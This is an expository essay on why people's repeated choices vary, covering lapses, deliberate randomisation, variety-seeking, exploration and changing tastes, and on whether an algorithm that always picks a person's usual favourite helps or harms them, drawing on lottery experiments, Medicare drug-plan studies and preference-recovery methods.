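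In one dominated pair, students chose between 17 tokens for certain and an even chance of 17 or 18. The average payoffs differed by only half a token, worth 2.5 cents, but 94% of students gave the same answer every time. In one of the hard pairs, the average payoffs differed by more than seven tokens, but one lottery had a better worst case and the other had a better chance of a large prize. At least 39% of students changed their answer on that pair. Agranov and Ortoleva also estimated each student's risk tolerance and used it to calculate the difference in expected utility between the options in each pair. These differences accounted for little of the gap between hard questions and the rest in how often students changed their answers.

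That counts against the plain logit model. With one value of k per person, the model predicts nearly random choices between any two options that are nearly tied in value, even if one is at least as good as the other in every respect. People seem to waver because each option is better in some respects and worse in others. This is always true of Ana's flats, so she may well reverse her choices more often than the gap in value would suggest.

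### Lapses and imprecise valuation

The simplest explanation for a reversal is a lapse. A person misreads a question, loses concentration or presses the wrong key, and the choice has nothing to do with what they want. Harless and Camerer modelled such lapses in 1994 by giving every choice the same chance of error.

If lapses are equally likely on all questions, we can estimate how common they are from the dominated pairs, where there is no good reason to choose the worse lottery. On average, 2.3% of Agranov and Ortoleva's students varied their choices on a dominated pair, which is a reversal rate of about 1.6%. Lapses would therefore account for less than 2 percentage points of the roughly 30% reversal rate on hard questions. People may lapse more when a question is tiring, but the model with a constant error rate also does poorly on its own in most of the comparisons Braga reviews.

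Overruling a lapse helps the person, who would usually correct it at once if someone pointed it out. Lapses can be recognized because they also occur on questions with an obvious answer.

Imprecise valuation is a subtler kind of error, represented in Hey and Orme's model by the random part of utility. Psychologists use the drift diffusion model to give a similar account of what happens during the decision. At each moment the person receives a noisy signal about which option is better and adds it to a running total. They choose one option if the total reaches an upper limit and the other if it reaches a lower limit. If the options are close in value, the total drifts slowly, so the decision takes longer and the noise is more likely to carry it to the wrong limit.

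If someone switches because of random errors, picking the option they usually choose helps, because the errors cancel out over many choices. The signs of such errors are slow decisions and a reversal rate that rises smoothly as the gap in value narrows. Many experiments have found that people reverse more when the expected values are closer. However, Agranov and Ortoleva point out that those experiments mostly used pairs that were both close in value and hard, so they could not separate the effect of closeness from the effect of difficulty.

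Some of the variation seems to come from inside the person. Spicer and Sanborn suspected that earlier experiments had created inconsistency by shuffling the questions, so they ran two experiments in which they controlled the order. They found strong evidence that order made no difference to how consistently people chose, and they attribute the variation to internal noise. Their result doesn't show whether this noise affects how accurately people value the options or what they want. Braga describes a comparison in which the best-fitting model combined occasional lapses with preferences that themselves vary from one choice to the next.

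### Choosing at random on purpose

People may also vary their answers deliberately. Agranov and Ortoleva tested this in the second main part of their experiment. They asked about each of seven of the ten pairs three times in a row, and told the students about the repeats in advance. Nobody could have forgotten the previous answer, and a preference that changes with mood should hardly change in the few seconds between repeats. The experimenters would pay for only one randomly chosen round of the whole experiment, so the students could not collect different lotteries by varying their answers.

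Even so, 71% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once, compared with 90% when the repeats were far apart. Again, they did this almost only on hard questions, and no one changed their answer on the dominated pair. In a questionnaire afterwards, most of those who had changed answers said they had done it on purpose, typically to hedge or diversify.

Since only one round would count, giving different answers to the same question was like tossing a coin to decide between the two lotteries. That may appeal to someone who is unsure how much risk to take. Suppose one lottery is worth $10 to her when she feels bold and $4 when she feels cautious, while the other is worth $4 when she feels bold and $10 when she feels cautious. If she judges each option by the lower of its two values, both lotteries are worth $4. A coin toss between them is worth more than $4 to her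 in both moods, so she prefers the toss to either lottery.

In the first part of the experiment, the students could also pay one token, or 5 cents, to have the computer toss a coin for them. About 29% did so at least once. Indifference between the lotteries can't explain why they paid, because an indifferent student could have taken either one for free. But each round had only a 1 in 61 chance of counting, so the expected cost of the coin was less than a tenth of a cent, and paying it doesn't show that the students cared much about the toss.

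Agranov and Ortoleva grouped the 80 students by when their choices varied. Five never varied, and 18 varied only when the repeats were far apart, as one would expect from errors or passing moods. Eight fitted none of the models. The other 49 varied both when the repeats were far apart and when they were consecutive, which only deliberate randomisation explains under Agranov and Ortoleva's assumptions. The main assumption is that a person's preferences and evaluation of the options stay the same between consecutive repeats. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that the test is not decisive if preferences can change from one second to the next.

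The result has held up with other lotteries. In *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025), 109 students in Rome chose between pairs of lotteries, facing each pair four times at intervals and then three times in a row. The share who varied their choice fell from 38% to 27% on hard pairs and from 34% to 20% on easy pairs. Manghi and colleagues interpret the fall as noise and the remaining variation as deliberate. But being asked four times gives a person more chances to vary than being asked three times. If everyone's probability of choosing each lottery had stayed the same, a fourth repeat alone would have raised the 27% to between 32% and 35%. That would leave only about 4 to 7 points of the 11-point fall on hard pairs for noise to explain.

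In Rome, unlike in Los Angeles, choices varied almost as much for easy pairs as for hard ones. Students varied most when striking features, such as the chance of winning nothing and the chance of the top prize, favored different options. Manghi and colleagues suggest that attention shifts between such features, and that people sometimes "test" the more striking option. But if attention shifts by itself, some of the variation they call deliberate may be closer to Ana's changing weight on commuting time.

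There is also evidence from outside the laboratory. The overview *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes a study by Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker of a German clearing house for university applications. Applicants had to submit several rankings of universities at the same time, only one of which would count. About 14% submitted rankings that contradicted each other, even where doing so could give them no strategic advantage.

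A model that always picks the favourite would remove the hedge. If a person prefers a coin toss to either lottery, giving them the same lottery every time leaves them worse off by their own standards. The model could instead randomise in the same proportions as the person, but then it would no longer remove inconsistency.

A deliberate mixture can still be a mistake. Suppose a ball has a 75% chance of being red and is otherwise blue, and you win a prize for guessing the colour. Always guessing red wins 75% of the time. Guessing red 75% of the time and blue otherwise wins only 62.5% (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). People mix in tasks like this. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had participants make the same choice 20 times, and in one version told them after each choice whether it was the one that counted. Participants then mixed much less where one option dominated, but not elsewhere. A filter that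 removed inconsistency would have helped people avoid the dominated options, but harmed those who still wanted to mix when the choice was presented more clearly.

It is uncertain how often people hedge in everyday purchases. The same overview describes an experiment in which about a third of participants chose a coin toss when the alternatives were €7.50 for themselves or €5 each for themselves and another person. When the alternatives were money or a mug for themselves, only 6% chose the coin toss. Ana's choice of flat is riskier than the choice between money and a mug, but it also mostly affects her own consumption.

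### Wanting variety and trying things out

A person may vary their choices to hedge, because they want a mixture of chances, or for variety, because they want to have different things over time. Lottery experiments are designed to exclude the desire for variety, since participants usually receive only one of the options they choose. We can therefore learn little from them about repeated choices in which the person gets everything they pick, such as meals, music or routes to work.

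Suppose Ana has soup for lunch on 60% of working days and curry on the other 40%. A logit model would estimate a modest preference for soup and choose soup every day. If she likes variety, she would enjoy those lunches less than the ones she would have chosen herself. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate more precise, without correcting the mistake.

The order of her choices reveals her motive. If she decided independently each day, she would switch dishes on 48% of days (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If she never had curry twice in a row, she would switch on 80%. A plain logit model ignores the order, but an analyst could include yesterday's lunch as a feature of today's options. The model would then assign soup a lower value on the day after she had soup.

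People also vary their choices to find out what they like. Kovalenko and colleagues list several benefits of doing so, including discovering what options exist, refining one's preferences by sampling, and learning from trial and error. If Ana has cycled to work only twice, both times in the rain, her record will show a preference for the tram. A model that always sends her by tram will save her some unpleasant mornings, but it will also prevent her from learning what the ride is like in good weather. The harm grows with the number of choices she has left to make.

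If people vary their choices to explore, the variation should fade as they gain experience, and it should favour options they have rarely tried. Hey (2001), in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, found that noise in lottery choices declined with repetition for some participants but stayed high for others, so a lack of experience can't fully explain it. Agranov and Ortoleva likewise reject the explanation that their students were still discovering their preferences, because most of them kept varying their choices late in the session. But the students saw no results until the end, so they had little to gain from trying an option. An experiment on exploration would have to let people experience what they chose before choosing again.

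### Circumstances that the record leaves out

Two choices can look identical in the data even though the person faced different situations. For example, Ana picks a larger lunch when she has skipped breakfast, and she goes to a restaurant she finds dull when a friend who can't eat nuts is joining her.

Sifar and Srivastava's second experiment shows how large this effect can be when the missing circumstance is the information a person had. They gave 47 people the same type of problem as before, but without describing the options. Participants had to click on each option to see sample payoffs. They could do this as many times as they liked before making a choice that counted. Someone who repeated a problem a week later would see a new random sample and might get a different impression of which option paid better.

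Across all the repeated problems, kappa was 0.33, about the same as when people read descriptions. Sifar and Srivastava also looked only at problems where the difference between the two options' average payoffs in a person's sample was almost the same both times, and there kappa was between 0.73 and 0.78. For someone who takes the risky option half the time, that means reversing 11% to 14% of choices instead of 34%. The comparison may exaggerate the effect if the samples tended to match on problems that were easier anyway, but most of the apparent inconsistency seems to have been a reasonable response to different evidence.

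A model that imposed the usual favourite would have ignored that evidence, and it would harm Ana in the same way if it sent her to a restaurant where her friend can't eat. If choices vary because of a circumstance missing from the data, the variation will shrink once someone records that circumstance. An analyst without records of breakfasts or dinner companions can't check for this, so the reversals will look just like error.

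Moods are a harder case. After her train stalls, Ana is willing to pay more for a shorter commute, even though the flat's distance from work hasn't changed. Whether a model should treat her mood as a relevant circumstance or as a disturbance depends on what counts as an error.

### Lasting changes of taste

Finally, Ana's preferences may have changed. If she starts a family or grows tired of the city centre, her old choices are evidence of what she used to want. A model fitted to them would consistently pick flats she no longer likes.

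It takes more than two answers to tell a lasting change from a momentary one, since both look like a single reversal. Suppose Ana picks the nearer flat four times and then the cheaper flat four times. A model fitted to all eight choices would rate the two flats equally, because she chose each equally often. But her choices switched once and didn't switch back, whereas eight independent coin tosses would switch three or four times on average. Giving more weight to recent choices lets a model reflect such a change sooner, but its estimates of how much she values distance and price then depend on fewer choices.

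Lasting changes in taste cannot explain most of the reversals in these experiments. Agranov and Ortoleva's students reversed about 30% of their choices on hard questions within a single session of about 45 minutes, which is too short for most tastes to change for good. The Berlin participants reversed at a similar rate over two weeks, although their lotteries were different and included many easy pairs. The Berlin group was stable as a whole, but individuals could still have changed if some became more cautious while others became bolder. Gaps of minutes or weeks are also too short to show how long a model of Ana's preferences would remain accurate. If she uses it for years, it will need new choices that she has made herself.

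### Causes, signs and effects

More than one of these causes can be at work in the same person, so each sign is a clue and not a proof.

| Cause of the reversal | Observable sign | Effect of always picking the usual favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse of attention | Occurs even when one option is plainly better | Helps |
| Imprecise valuation | Slow decisions; more reversals as the gap in value narrows | Helps, but only a little near a tie |
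| Deliberate randomisation | Continues when repeats are announced and consecutive; the person may pay for a coin toss | Harms by removing the hedge, unless the mixing was itself a mistake |
| Wanting variety | Switches more often than independent choices would | Harms |
| Exploration | Favours rarely tried options and fades with experience | Harms, especially early on |
| Unrecorded circumstances | Variation shrinks once the circumstance is in the record | Harms if the circumstance changes what the options are worth |
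| Lasting change of taste | Choices switch and do not switch back | Harms until the model is refitted |

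## When does a changed choice count as an error?

Economists interpret the random part of utility in two ways, both of which predict exactly the same choices. Under the error interpretation, it is a mistake that does not count towards the person's welfare, while under the changing-taste interpretation, it is a real preference that lasts only a moment and does count. The same record of choices can therefore support the conclusion that a personal choice model helps Ana or that it harms her, depending on which interpretation is right.

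### What the model gains or loses

The formulas and figures below are simple arithmetic on the logit model, not findings from a published study. They assume the analyst has estimated Ana's fixed utilities correctly.

Suppose the nearer flat is ahead by d in fixed utility, so the model always picks it. Ana picks the cheaper flat with probability 1/(1 + exp(k·d)). If she is making an error on those evenings, each error costs her d, and the model saves her that amount. Its average gain per choice is the cost of an error times the chance of one:

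gain = d / (1 + exp(k·d))

Now suppose her tastes really do change. Let x be the amount by which the random part favours the cheaper flat on a given evening. Ana picks the cheaper flat only when x is greater than d, and it is then better for her by x − d. The model still picks the nearer flat, so she loses x − d. On all other evenings she would pick the nearer flat herself, so she loses nothing.

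To average these losses, we can use a standard fact about any quantity that is never negative. Its average equals the area under the curve that shows how likely it is to exceed each level. In the logit model, the chance that x exceeds a level t is 1/(1 + exp(k·t)). The area under that curve from t = d upwards is

loss = (1/k) · ln(1 + exp(−k·d))

where ln is the natural logarithm. (To check this, note that −(1/k)·ln(1 + exp(−k·t)) has a slope of exactly 1/(1 + exp(k·t)) and shrinks to zero as t grows.)

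Both interpretations may be partly right. If a share s of the variation is error, the model's average effect is s × gain − (1 − s) × loss. The model therefore helps on average only when s is above the break-even share, loss/(gain + loss). The average is the same whether Ana's random part is all error on a share s of evenings or a share s of it is error every evening.

| d (with k = 1) | Ana picks the cheaper flat | Gain if this is error | Loss if this is taste | Break-even share of error |
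|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.09 | 0.60 | 87% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.27 | 0.31 | 54% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.14 | 0.05 | 25% |

If a unit is worth €50 in rent, the model at d = 1 saves Ana €13 a month if the variation in her choices is error, but costs her about €16 if it is taste. It therefore helps her only if more than about 54% of the variation is error. At d = 3, the possible gain is €7 and the possible loss is €2.40, so 25% is enough.

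The threshold falls because Ana loses different amounts from a mistake and from being overruled when her taste has changed. If she picks the cheaper flat by mistake, she loses the whole of d. If her taste has changed and the model overrules her, she loses only the amount by which her mood outweighed d, which in the logit model averages between 1 and 1.4 units whatever the size of d. So overruling her looks safest when her choice goes most strongly against her usual preferences. That depends on the logit assumption that large values of x are very rare. In practice, a choice that goes far against the pattern may have a strong reason that the record doesn't include, such as the nightclub under the nearer flat.

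The break-even share depends only on the product k·d, and so only on how often Ana chooses something other than her favourite. An analyst can calculate it without valuing anything in euros. If Ana chooses something else on 10% of evenings, the break-even share is about 32%.

The loss also depends on Ana's mood lasting as long as the consequences of her choice. That is plausible for lunch, because a craving for curry lasts about as long as the meal. But if she picks a flat because of a stalled train, she will have forgotten the train by the next morning and will be paying the rent for a year. Even someone who thinks momentary preferences count might give this one much less than full weight.

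### Why the gain is small

Under the error interpretation, the average gain is largest when k·d is about 1.28, where it equals about 0.28/k. With k = 1, Ana can gain at most about €14 a month on average from a choice between two flats, however much is at stake, because logit errors are most common when little is at stake. A more consistent person with k = 3 could gain at most about €5 a month.

The loss also has a limit. It is largest at an exact tie, where it reaches ln(2)/k, or about 0.69/k. For Ana, this is about €35 a month, roughly two and a half times the most she can gain from the model. An analyst who is unsure how to interpret the variation could limit the loss by letting Ana decide whenever the options are nearly tied.

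Rare lapses unrelated to the stakes would make the gain larger. Suppose Ana misreads a listing and picks the wrong flat 1% of the time, however much the two flats differ in value to her. If that difference is d, a model that prevents these lapses gains her 0.01 × d on average, which has no upper limit. If the nearer flat is worth €500 a month more to her, preventing lapses gains her €5 a month, while preventing logit errors gains her about two cents. At €2,000 a month, preventing lapses gains her €20, which is above the logit maximum. Overruling a misreading also carries no risk of overriding a change in her taste.

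The logit limit may also be too low for choices that involve a trade-off. Agranov and Ortoleva's students changed their answers to hard questions even when the options differed a good deal in value. If those changes were errors, some of them lost more value than a logit model allows. But most of the students who changed their answers said they had done so on purpose, so where the potential gain is larger, there is also more reason to doubt that the changes were errors.

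### Where the two interpretations come from

Psychologists developed the first models of random choice to study perception. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed that a stimulus, such as the weight of an object, produces a sensation that varies from moment to moment, and that people comparing two stimuli choose the one that produces the stronger sensation. If someone lifts two objects and says the lighter one is heavier, the variation has clearly caused an error.

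In 1959, R. Duncan Luce instead gave each option a fixed score and made the chance of choosing it proportional to that score. If the score is exp(k·V), the chance of choosing A over B is exp(k·V(A)) / (exp(k·V(A)) + exp(k·V(B))), which is the logit formula again. Kovalenko and colleagues treat Thurstone's model as an early example of models in which utility fluctuates, and Luce's as an early example of models in which utility is fixed and choice is probabilistic.

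In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden made random utility a practical tool for studying choices such as how people travel to work. A traveller who takes the bus may know that a friend rides the same route, while the analyst knows only the fares and times. The random part of the model then stands for what the analyst can't see, and the traveller has made no mistake. Kovalenko and colleagues describe this as one of several views in the literature. They write that another prevalent view is that people try to choose the best option but misjudge it or slip when carrying out the choice.

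Economists who follow McFadden usually count the random part when they measure welfare. They assume that people get the option with the highest total utility, and calculate the average of that highest utility. In the logit model this gives a formula known as the log-sum:

(1/k) · ln(exp(k·V(A)) + exp(k·V(B)))

If A is the better flat, the log-sum equals V(A) + (1/k)·ln(1 + exp(−k·d)), leaving out a constant that is the same for every set of options. The second term is the loss from the previous calculation. It is the value of having the cheaper flat on the list, and a model that never picks that flat loses this value.

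Counting the whole random part can lead to odd results. Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, points out that in these models an extra option always raises expected utility, even if another option is better in every respect. If the agency sent Ana only one listing and then sent it again, the log-sum would rise by ln(2)/k, or about €35 a month, because the model treats the copy as a new flat with its own independent random part. This is a good reason to doubt that all of the random part reflects something people want, but it doesn't show that all of it is error, since some may come from a poor choice of model.

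Banzhaf's own method minimises the random part. He looks for preferences that would explain a household's choices without it, and adds the smallest errors needed where no such preferences exist. He applied the method to a survey of residents of the Southern Appalachian mountains, who had chosen between programmes to restore streams, forests and bird populations damaged by acid rain. The errors averaged about $0.75, compared with about $75 in a mixed logit model (a logit model in which people can have different weights). He needed no error for 88% of households.

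This comparison does not prove that the households were consistent, because Banzhaf's method makes the errors as small as the data allow, and a flexible description of preferences can fit a few choices almost perfectly. His range for what the average household would pay for a set of improvements was also wide, from $44 to $210, while the mixed logit estimate was $49. But the comparison does show that the size of the residual depends heavily on the model. An analyst who describes Ana's preferences with two weights will find more apparent inconsistency, and so more for a personal choice model to remove, than an analyst who allows for more complicated preferences.

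### The dispute over Medicare drug plans

In 2006 Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, began to cover prescription drugs under Part D. Private insurers sell the plans, and a typical person could choose from more than 40. Abaluck and Gruber (2011), in *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, used pharmacy records to work out what 477,393 people would have paid under each plan available to them. By "inconsistencies" they mean choices that a fully informed person would not make, rather than different answers to a repeated question.

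Only 12.2% of people had chosen the cheapest plan. On average, people could have saved 30.9% of their total spending on premiums and drugs by switching to it. Protection against large bills can make a more expensive plan worth buying, but it explained only part of the difference. The typical person could still have saved 23.3% by switching to a plan with no more financial risk than the one they had.

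Abaluck and Gruber then fitted logit models to the choices and compared the weights with those that sensible preferences would imply. An extra dollar of premium costs a person the same as an extra dollar of expected payments at the pharmacy, so the two should have equal weight. In the models that allowed for differences between insurers, premiums had more than five times the weight of pharmacy payments.

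People also seemed to pay for features that did little for them. The standard plan had a gap (the "donut hole") in which it paid nothing towards drugs once spending passed a certain level. People were willing to pay over $300 more for full coverage of the gap than it would save them, and the average saving was about $99. Roughly 10% of both low and high spenders on drugs bought this coverage, although the low spenders would never reach the gap.

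People may know more about their health than their pharmacy records show, so Abaluck and Gruber allowed for private knowledge of future drug needs. They estimated that people anticipated about 60% of the differences in cost that past records could not predict. Even with this allowance, premiums had more than four times the weight of pharmacy payments in people's choices. A third finding, that people hardly valued protection against risk, held up less well in this test.

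To measure the harm, Abaluck and Gruber defined a "normative utility function", the standard by which they judged whether a person was better off. It gave equal weight to premiums and pharmacy payments, and also included financial risk and plan quality. By this standard, people would have been better off by about 27% of their total costs if they had all chosen the best plan, or about $260 for someone with the sample's average costs of $953.

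That function excludes both the extra liking for features such as gap coverage and the random part of utility, so the 27% relies on the error interpretation. The choice of interpretation greatly affects the result. In one of the logit models, a $100 rise in the premium lowers utility by 0.52 units, so one unit is worth about $190. If 40 plans were equally good on every measured feature, the log-sum value of choosing one rather than receiving one at random would be ln(40) × $190, or about $700. Differences in quality among real plans would lower that figure, but it could still be larger than the whole estimated loss.

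Jonathan Ketcham, Nicolai Kuminoff and Christopher Powers objected in a comment also titled *Choice inconsistencies among the elderly* (2016). They argued that an apparent mistake may reflect real preferences that the analyst has failed to measure. They tested whether each choice was compatible with basic axioms of consumer theory for someone with full information, without assuming a particular formula for utility. They found that 79% of enrolment decisions from 2006 to 2010 were compatible. They also reported that their model predicted new choices better when they ruled out psychological biases.

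Abaluck and Gruber (2016) replied in the same issue, again under the title *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, that such tests are "inherently conservative" at detecting mistakes. This is a strong point, because a test of this kind accepts any choice that some reasonable preferences could explain, whether or not the person has those preferences. Someone who pays $300 more for a slightly better-rated insurer would pass whether they love good service or overlooked the difference in price. Abaluck and Gruber also reported that their model held up under the checks their critics had proposed and fitted the data better than a model without mistakes.

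It can both be true that 88% of people could have found a cheaper plan and that 79% of decisions were compatible with some sensible set of preferences. The 79% is an upper limit on the share of decisions free of the kind of mistake tested, provided the researchers measured costs and quality well. The 27% is an estimate of the harm if the normative utility function includes everything people care about. A separate study of government data, *Evolving Choice Inconsistencies in Choice of Prescription Drug Insurance* (Abaluck and Gruber, 2016), found that the savings people missed had grown over time, mainly because the plans had changed.

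Better predictions can show whether people really give premiums five times the weight of pharmacy payments, but not whether that is a mistake. The argument for calling it a mistake is that both are payments in the same currency, and that argument doesn't come from the data. No similar argument applies to Ana's case, because nothing makes a minute of commuting worth any particular amount of rent.

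The 27% combines the loss from giving too much weight to premiums with the loss from scatter around that pattern. A model fitted to a person's own choices would remove the scatter but copy the excessive weight, so the 27% is also not an estimate of the gain from such a model.

### The assumption that choice data cannot supply

With enough evenings of data, an analyst can estimate how often Ana picks each flat, and so estimate k·d. If the options include prices, the analyst can also express d in euros. What is missing is s, the share of the random part that is error. We can write Ana's welfare from a flat as

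W = V + (1 − s)·e

Setting s = 1 gives the error interpretation, and s = 0 gives the changing-taste interpretation. But Ana chooses by V + e whatever s is, so every value of s from 0 to 1 fits her record equally well. Doubling the number of evenings would improve the estimate of k·d but give no information about s. Banzhaf makes the same point about his own models, in which mistakes and passing tastes are "observationally equivalent".

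In *Choice and individual welfare*, Chambers and Hayashi (2008) argue more generally that nobody can distinguish, from choices alone, a person who makes mistakes from a person who has no consistent preference. They imagine that you are buying a gift for a friend who picks x when offered x or y, but picks y when offered x, y or z. You could give y, because your friend chose it from more options, or x, because your friend chose it when only x and y were offered, but you can't tell from these choices which to give.

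They then look for a reasonable rule for ranking options from inconsistent choices. Their main requirement is that if two sets of data, such as someone's weekday and weekend choices, each favour x over y, the combined data must favour x too. They add some further conditions, including that other options must not affect the ranking of x and y. They prove that any rule meeting all these requirements scores an option by multiplying how often the person chose it in each situation by a weight for that situation, then adding up the results. The weights have to come from what they call a "prior view" of how much each choice matters. The weights make no difference when choices are consistent, but can decide the result when choices conflict.

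Suppose Ana picks the nearer flat over the cheaper one on 90% of evenings after a stalled train, and on 30% of evenings after she has opened her bank statement. If both kinds of evening get equal weight, the nearer flat averages 60% and wins. If the analyst thinks Ana sees her situation more clearly after reading her bank statement, and gives those evenings three times the weight, the average falls to 45% and the cheaper flat wins. An analyst who fits one logit model to all her evenings, without recording trains or bank statements, has also made a judgement about weights, because each kind of evening then counts in proportion to how often it happens. Chambers and Hayashi allow that evidence other than choices, such as how people rate an outcome afterwards, could help in judging welfare.

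## How can an algorithm separate a person's preferences from noise?

An algorithm can separate a person's preferences from noise only by assuming something about the noise. Most methods assume that people pick the better option more often than the worse one. If that is true and the analyst has enough choices, these methods recover the person's stable preferences. But an analyst can't check the assumption using the choices alone, and even a correct method makes mistakes with the number of choices usually available for one person.

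The methods in this section estimate the fixed part of utility. They don't settle whether the random part counts towards welfare.

### Fitting a utility function

The most common method is to fit a logit model to one person's choices. Suppose Ana's analyst assumes that she values each minute saved at w euros of monthly rent. The model then has two unknowns, w and the consistency parameter k, and the analyst can estimate both from her repeated choices between two pairs of flats. If Ana picks the nearer flat half the time when it saves twenty minutes and costs €150 more, then twenty minutes are worth €150 to her, so w is €7.50. If she picks it 73% of the time when it costs only €100 more, a €50 advantage produces odds of 73 to 27. The natural logarithm of those odds is about 1, so k is about 1 with utility measured in units of €50.

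Real listings rarely repeat this neatly, so analysts use maximum likelihood. For any values of w and k, the logit formula gives the probability of each choice Ana made. Multiplying these probabilities, including those for pairs that came up only once, gives the likelihood of her whole record. A computer then searches for the w and k that make this likelihood largest.

A more flexible version estimates a person's utility function without assuming a formula for it. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, estimate utility for money from a person's choices between lotteries, along with the size of the logit error. They require that more money is never worse, that each extra euro adds no more utility than the one before, and that utility never rises faster than a set limit. These restrictions make up for some of the missing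 data, and in their numerical tests the method did better than one that used only the choices. But those tests used a simulated person who obeyed the model, so they show that the estimation works, not that people choose this way. Chen and Liu also list mood variation among the sources of response error, so their method would treat what Ana chose in the evening after the stalled train as a mistake.

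Different assumptions about noise can lead to different estimates. In the logit model with k = 1, the probability that Ana picks a flat that is worse by €500 is about 1 in 22,000. If she does so once by pressing the wrong key, fitting the model to that choice lowers k or changes w to make the choice more probable. One slip can therefore distort the model's choices between other flats. Under a model with a constant lapse rate of 2%, such a choice would occur once in fifty evenings, so one slip would hardly change the estimates. Because lapses alone fit people's choices poorly, analysts sometimes combine them with logit errors.

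A random preference model assumes that w itself varies. Each evening Ana has a different w and picks the best flat for that value. She would never pick a flat that is both more expensive and farther away, which fits Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, where dominated choices were rare. However, the analyst now has a distribution of weights and must decide which to use. Suppose w is €4 on 60% of evenings and €14 on the other 40%, so that it averages €8. If the nearer flat costs €100 more and saves twenty minutes, Ana picks the cheaper flat on 60% of evenings. But the twenty minutes are worth €160 to her on average, so the nearer flat is better by €60. A model would therefore pick the cheaper flat if it copied her usual choice, but the nearer one if it used her average weight.

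### Finding the closest ranking

Another approach is to find the ranking of options that best fits the person's choices, without using a formula for utility. In 1985 Houtman and Maks proposed removing the fewest choices necessary for a single ranking to explain the rest. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, also consider how severe each deviation is. For each choice, they count the available options that the ranking places above the chosen one. They call these "swaps" and select the ranking with the fewest swaps in total.

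Here is a version of one of their examples, with Ana choosing among three flats on 100 evenings:

| Flats on offer | Ana's choice | Evenings |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 45 |
| B and C | B | 45 |
| A and C | C | 5 |
| A, B and C | B | 5 |

Ana picks A over B, B over C and C over A, so no ranking fits all her choices. The ranking A, B, C fits the first two rows. Each choice in the other two rows needs one swap, because A ranks above the flat she chose, for a total of 10 swaps. The next best ranking, B, C, A, needs 45, because it contradicts every choice in the first row. The method therefore selects A, B, C, and its measure of inconsistency is 10 swaps over 100 choices, or 0.1 per choice. The personal choice model would then pick A over C, although Ana picked C every time she saw that pair.

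Houtman and Maks's method also selects A, B, C here, by removing the last ten choices. The two methods can disagree when lists have more than two options. Suppose Ana sees all three flats ten times and picks A six times and B four times. She also sees just B and C ten times, and picks B four times and C six times. The ranking A, C, B contradicts eight choices and the ranking A, B, C contradicts ten, so Houtman and Maks's method ranks C above B. But each time Ana picked B from the full list, she passed over C as well as A. Apesteguia and Ballester's method includes this by counting swaps. A, C, B requires 12 swaps and A, B, C requires 10, so their method ranks B above C.

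Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method finds the true ranking if, for any two options, the person picks the better one more often in total across the lists that contain both. This condition holds for logit errors and for constant lapse rates below one half. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert reach a similar result for choices between pairs in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2017). If the person picks the better option more than half the time, a ranking that disagrees with the fewest choices approaches the true one as data accumulate, under some technical conditions. The analyst doesn't need to know how often the person errs.

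The condition can fail if people overlook good options. If Ana prefers the nearer flat but notices it on only 40% of evenings, because the agency puts it at the bottom of the email, she will pick the cheaper flat 60% of the time. Both methods would rank the cheaper flat as the one she prefers, and data from more such evenings would only strengthen that result.

The results also depend on how much each list counts. Apesteguia and Ballester weight a list by how often it came up. Chambers and Hayashi score options by weighted choice frequencies, but first convert the choices from each list into shares. Otherwise, they point out, an option could score badly just because it was rarely on offer. In the 100-evening example, Ana always chose the same flat from a given list, so that flat gets a share of 1. If every list has equal weight, B scores 2 because Ana chose it from two lists, while A and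 C each score 1, so the best flat is now B instead of A.

Both answers are defensible. If the agency decided which pairs to send, the 45 evenings with A and B don't show that this comparison matters more to Ana. But 45 identical choices are much better evidence of a stable preference than five are. Before using equal weights, an analyst should consider whether the rarer lists have enough choices to produce reliable shares.

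### Using response times

In the random preference example, Ana usually picked the cheaper flat although the nearer one was better for her on average. On most evenings she slightly preferred the cheaper flat, and on the others she strongly preferred the nearer one. Her choices record only how often she preferred each flat, not how strongly. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) show in *Time Will Tell* that the time she takes to choose can supply some of the missing information.

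The method relies on the same pattern as the drift diffusion model, in which people choose faster when the options differ more in value. Ana would take longer to pick the cheaper flat when it is ahead by €20 than to pick the nearer flat when it is ahead by €180.

Let p be the share of evenings on which Ana picks X over Y, where p is more than half. Let F_X(t) be the share of her choices of X that she made within time t, and F_Y(t) the same for Y. If

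F_Y(t) ≤ (p/(1 − p)) · F_X(t) for every t,

then X has at least as high a fixed utility as Y, whatever the shape of the noise. In other words, for any time limit, Ana must have picked X within that limit at least as often as Y.

Suppose she picks the nearer flat over the cheaper one on 73 of 100 evenings. The test confirms that she prefers the nearer flat if it is ahead at every time limit, for example with 20 picks within three seconds against 5 for the cheaper flat. If those two counts were reversed, the test would be inconclusive, because her preference for the cheaper flat might be rarer but much stronger.

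The test works because a choice made within a given time implies that the momentary gap in utility was at least a certain size. If the person chooses X at least as often as Y within every time limit, then gaps above any given size favour X at least as often as they favour Y. The average gap across all sizes must therefore favour X or be zero. The random part of utility averages zero, so this average gap equals the difference in fixed utility.

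If the noise is also symmetric, an analyst can use response times to rank two flats that Ana has never compared. Suppose she usually picks flat Z over X and also over Y. For each pair, the analyst finds the time by which she had made a fraction (1 − p)/p of her choices of Z, where p is now the share of choices that went to Z. If she picked Z over X 80% of the time, she made the fastest quarter of those choices within this time. With symmetric noise, gaps of more than twice Z's average advantage are as common as gaps below zero, so this time corresponds to a gap of exactly twice the average advantage. If the time is four seconds for X and two seconds for Y, Z has a smaller advantage over X than over Y, so X must be better than Y.

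Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that data from any random utility model with symmetric noise, including the logit model, will pass their test, provided that people choose faster when the options differ more in value. An analyst who uses the test therefore loses nothing if the logit model is correct. The test also works despite unrelated disturbances, such as a phone call while Ana is choosing, as long as they don't systematically reverse the link between speed and value. That could happen if nearer flats had much longer descriptions, because Ana might pick them slowly while she was still reading.

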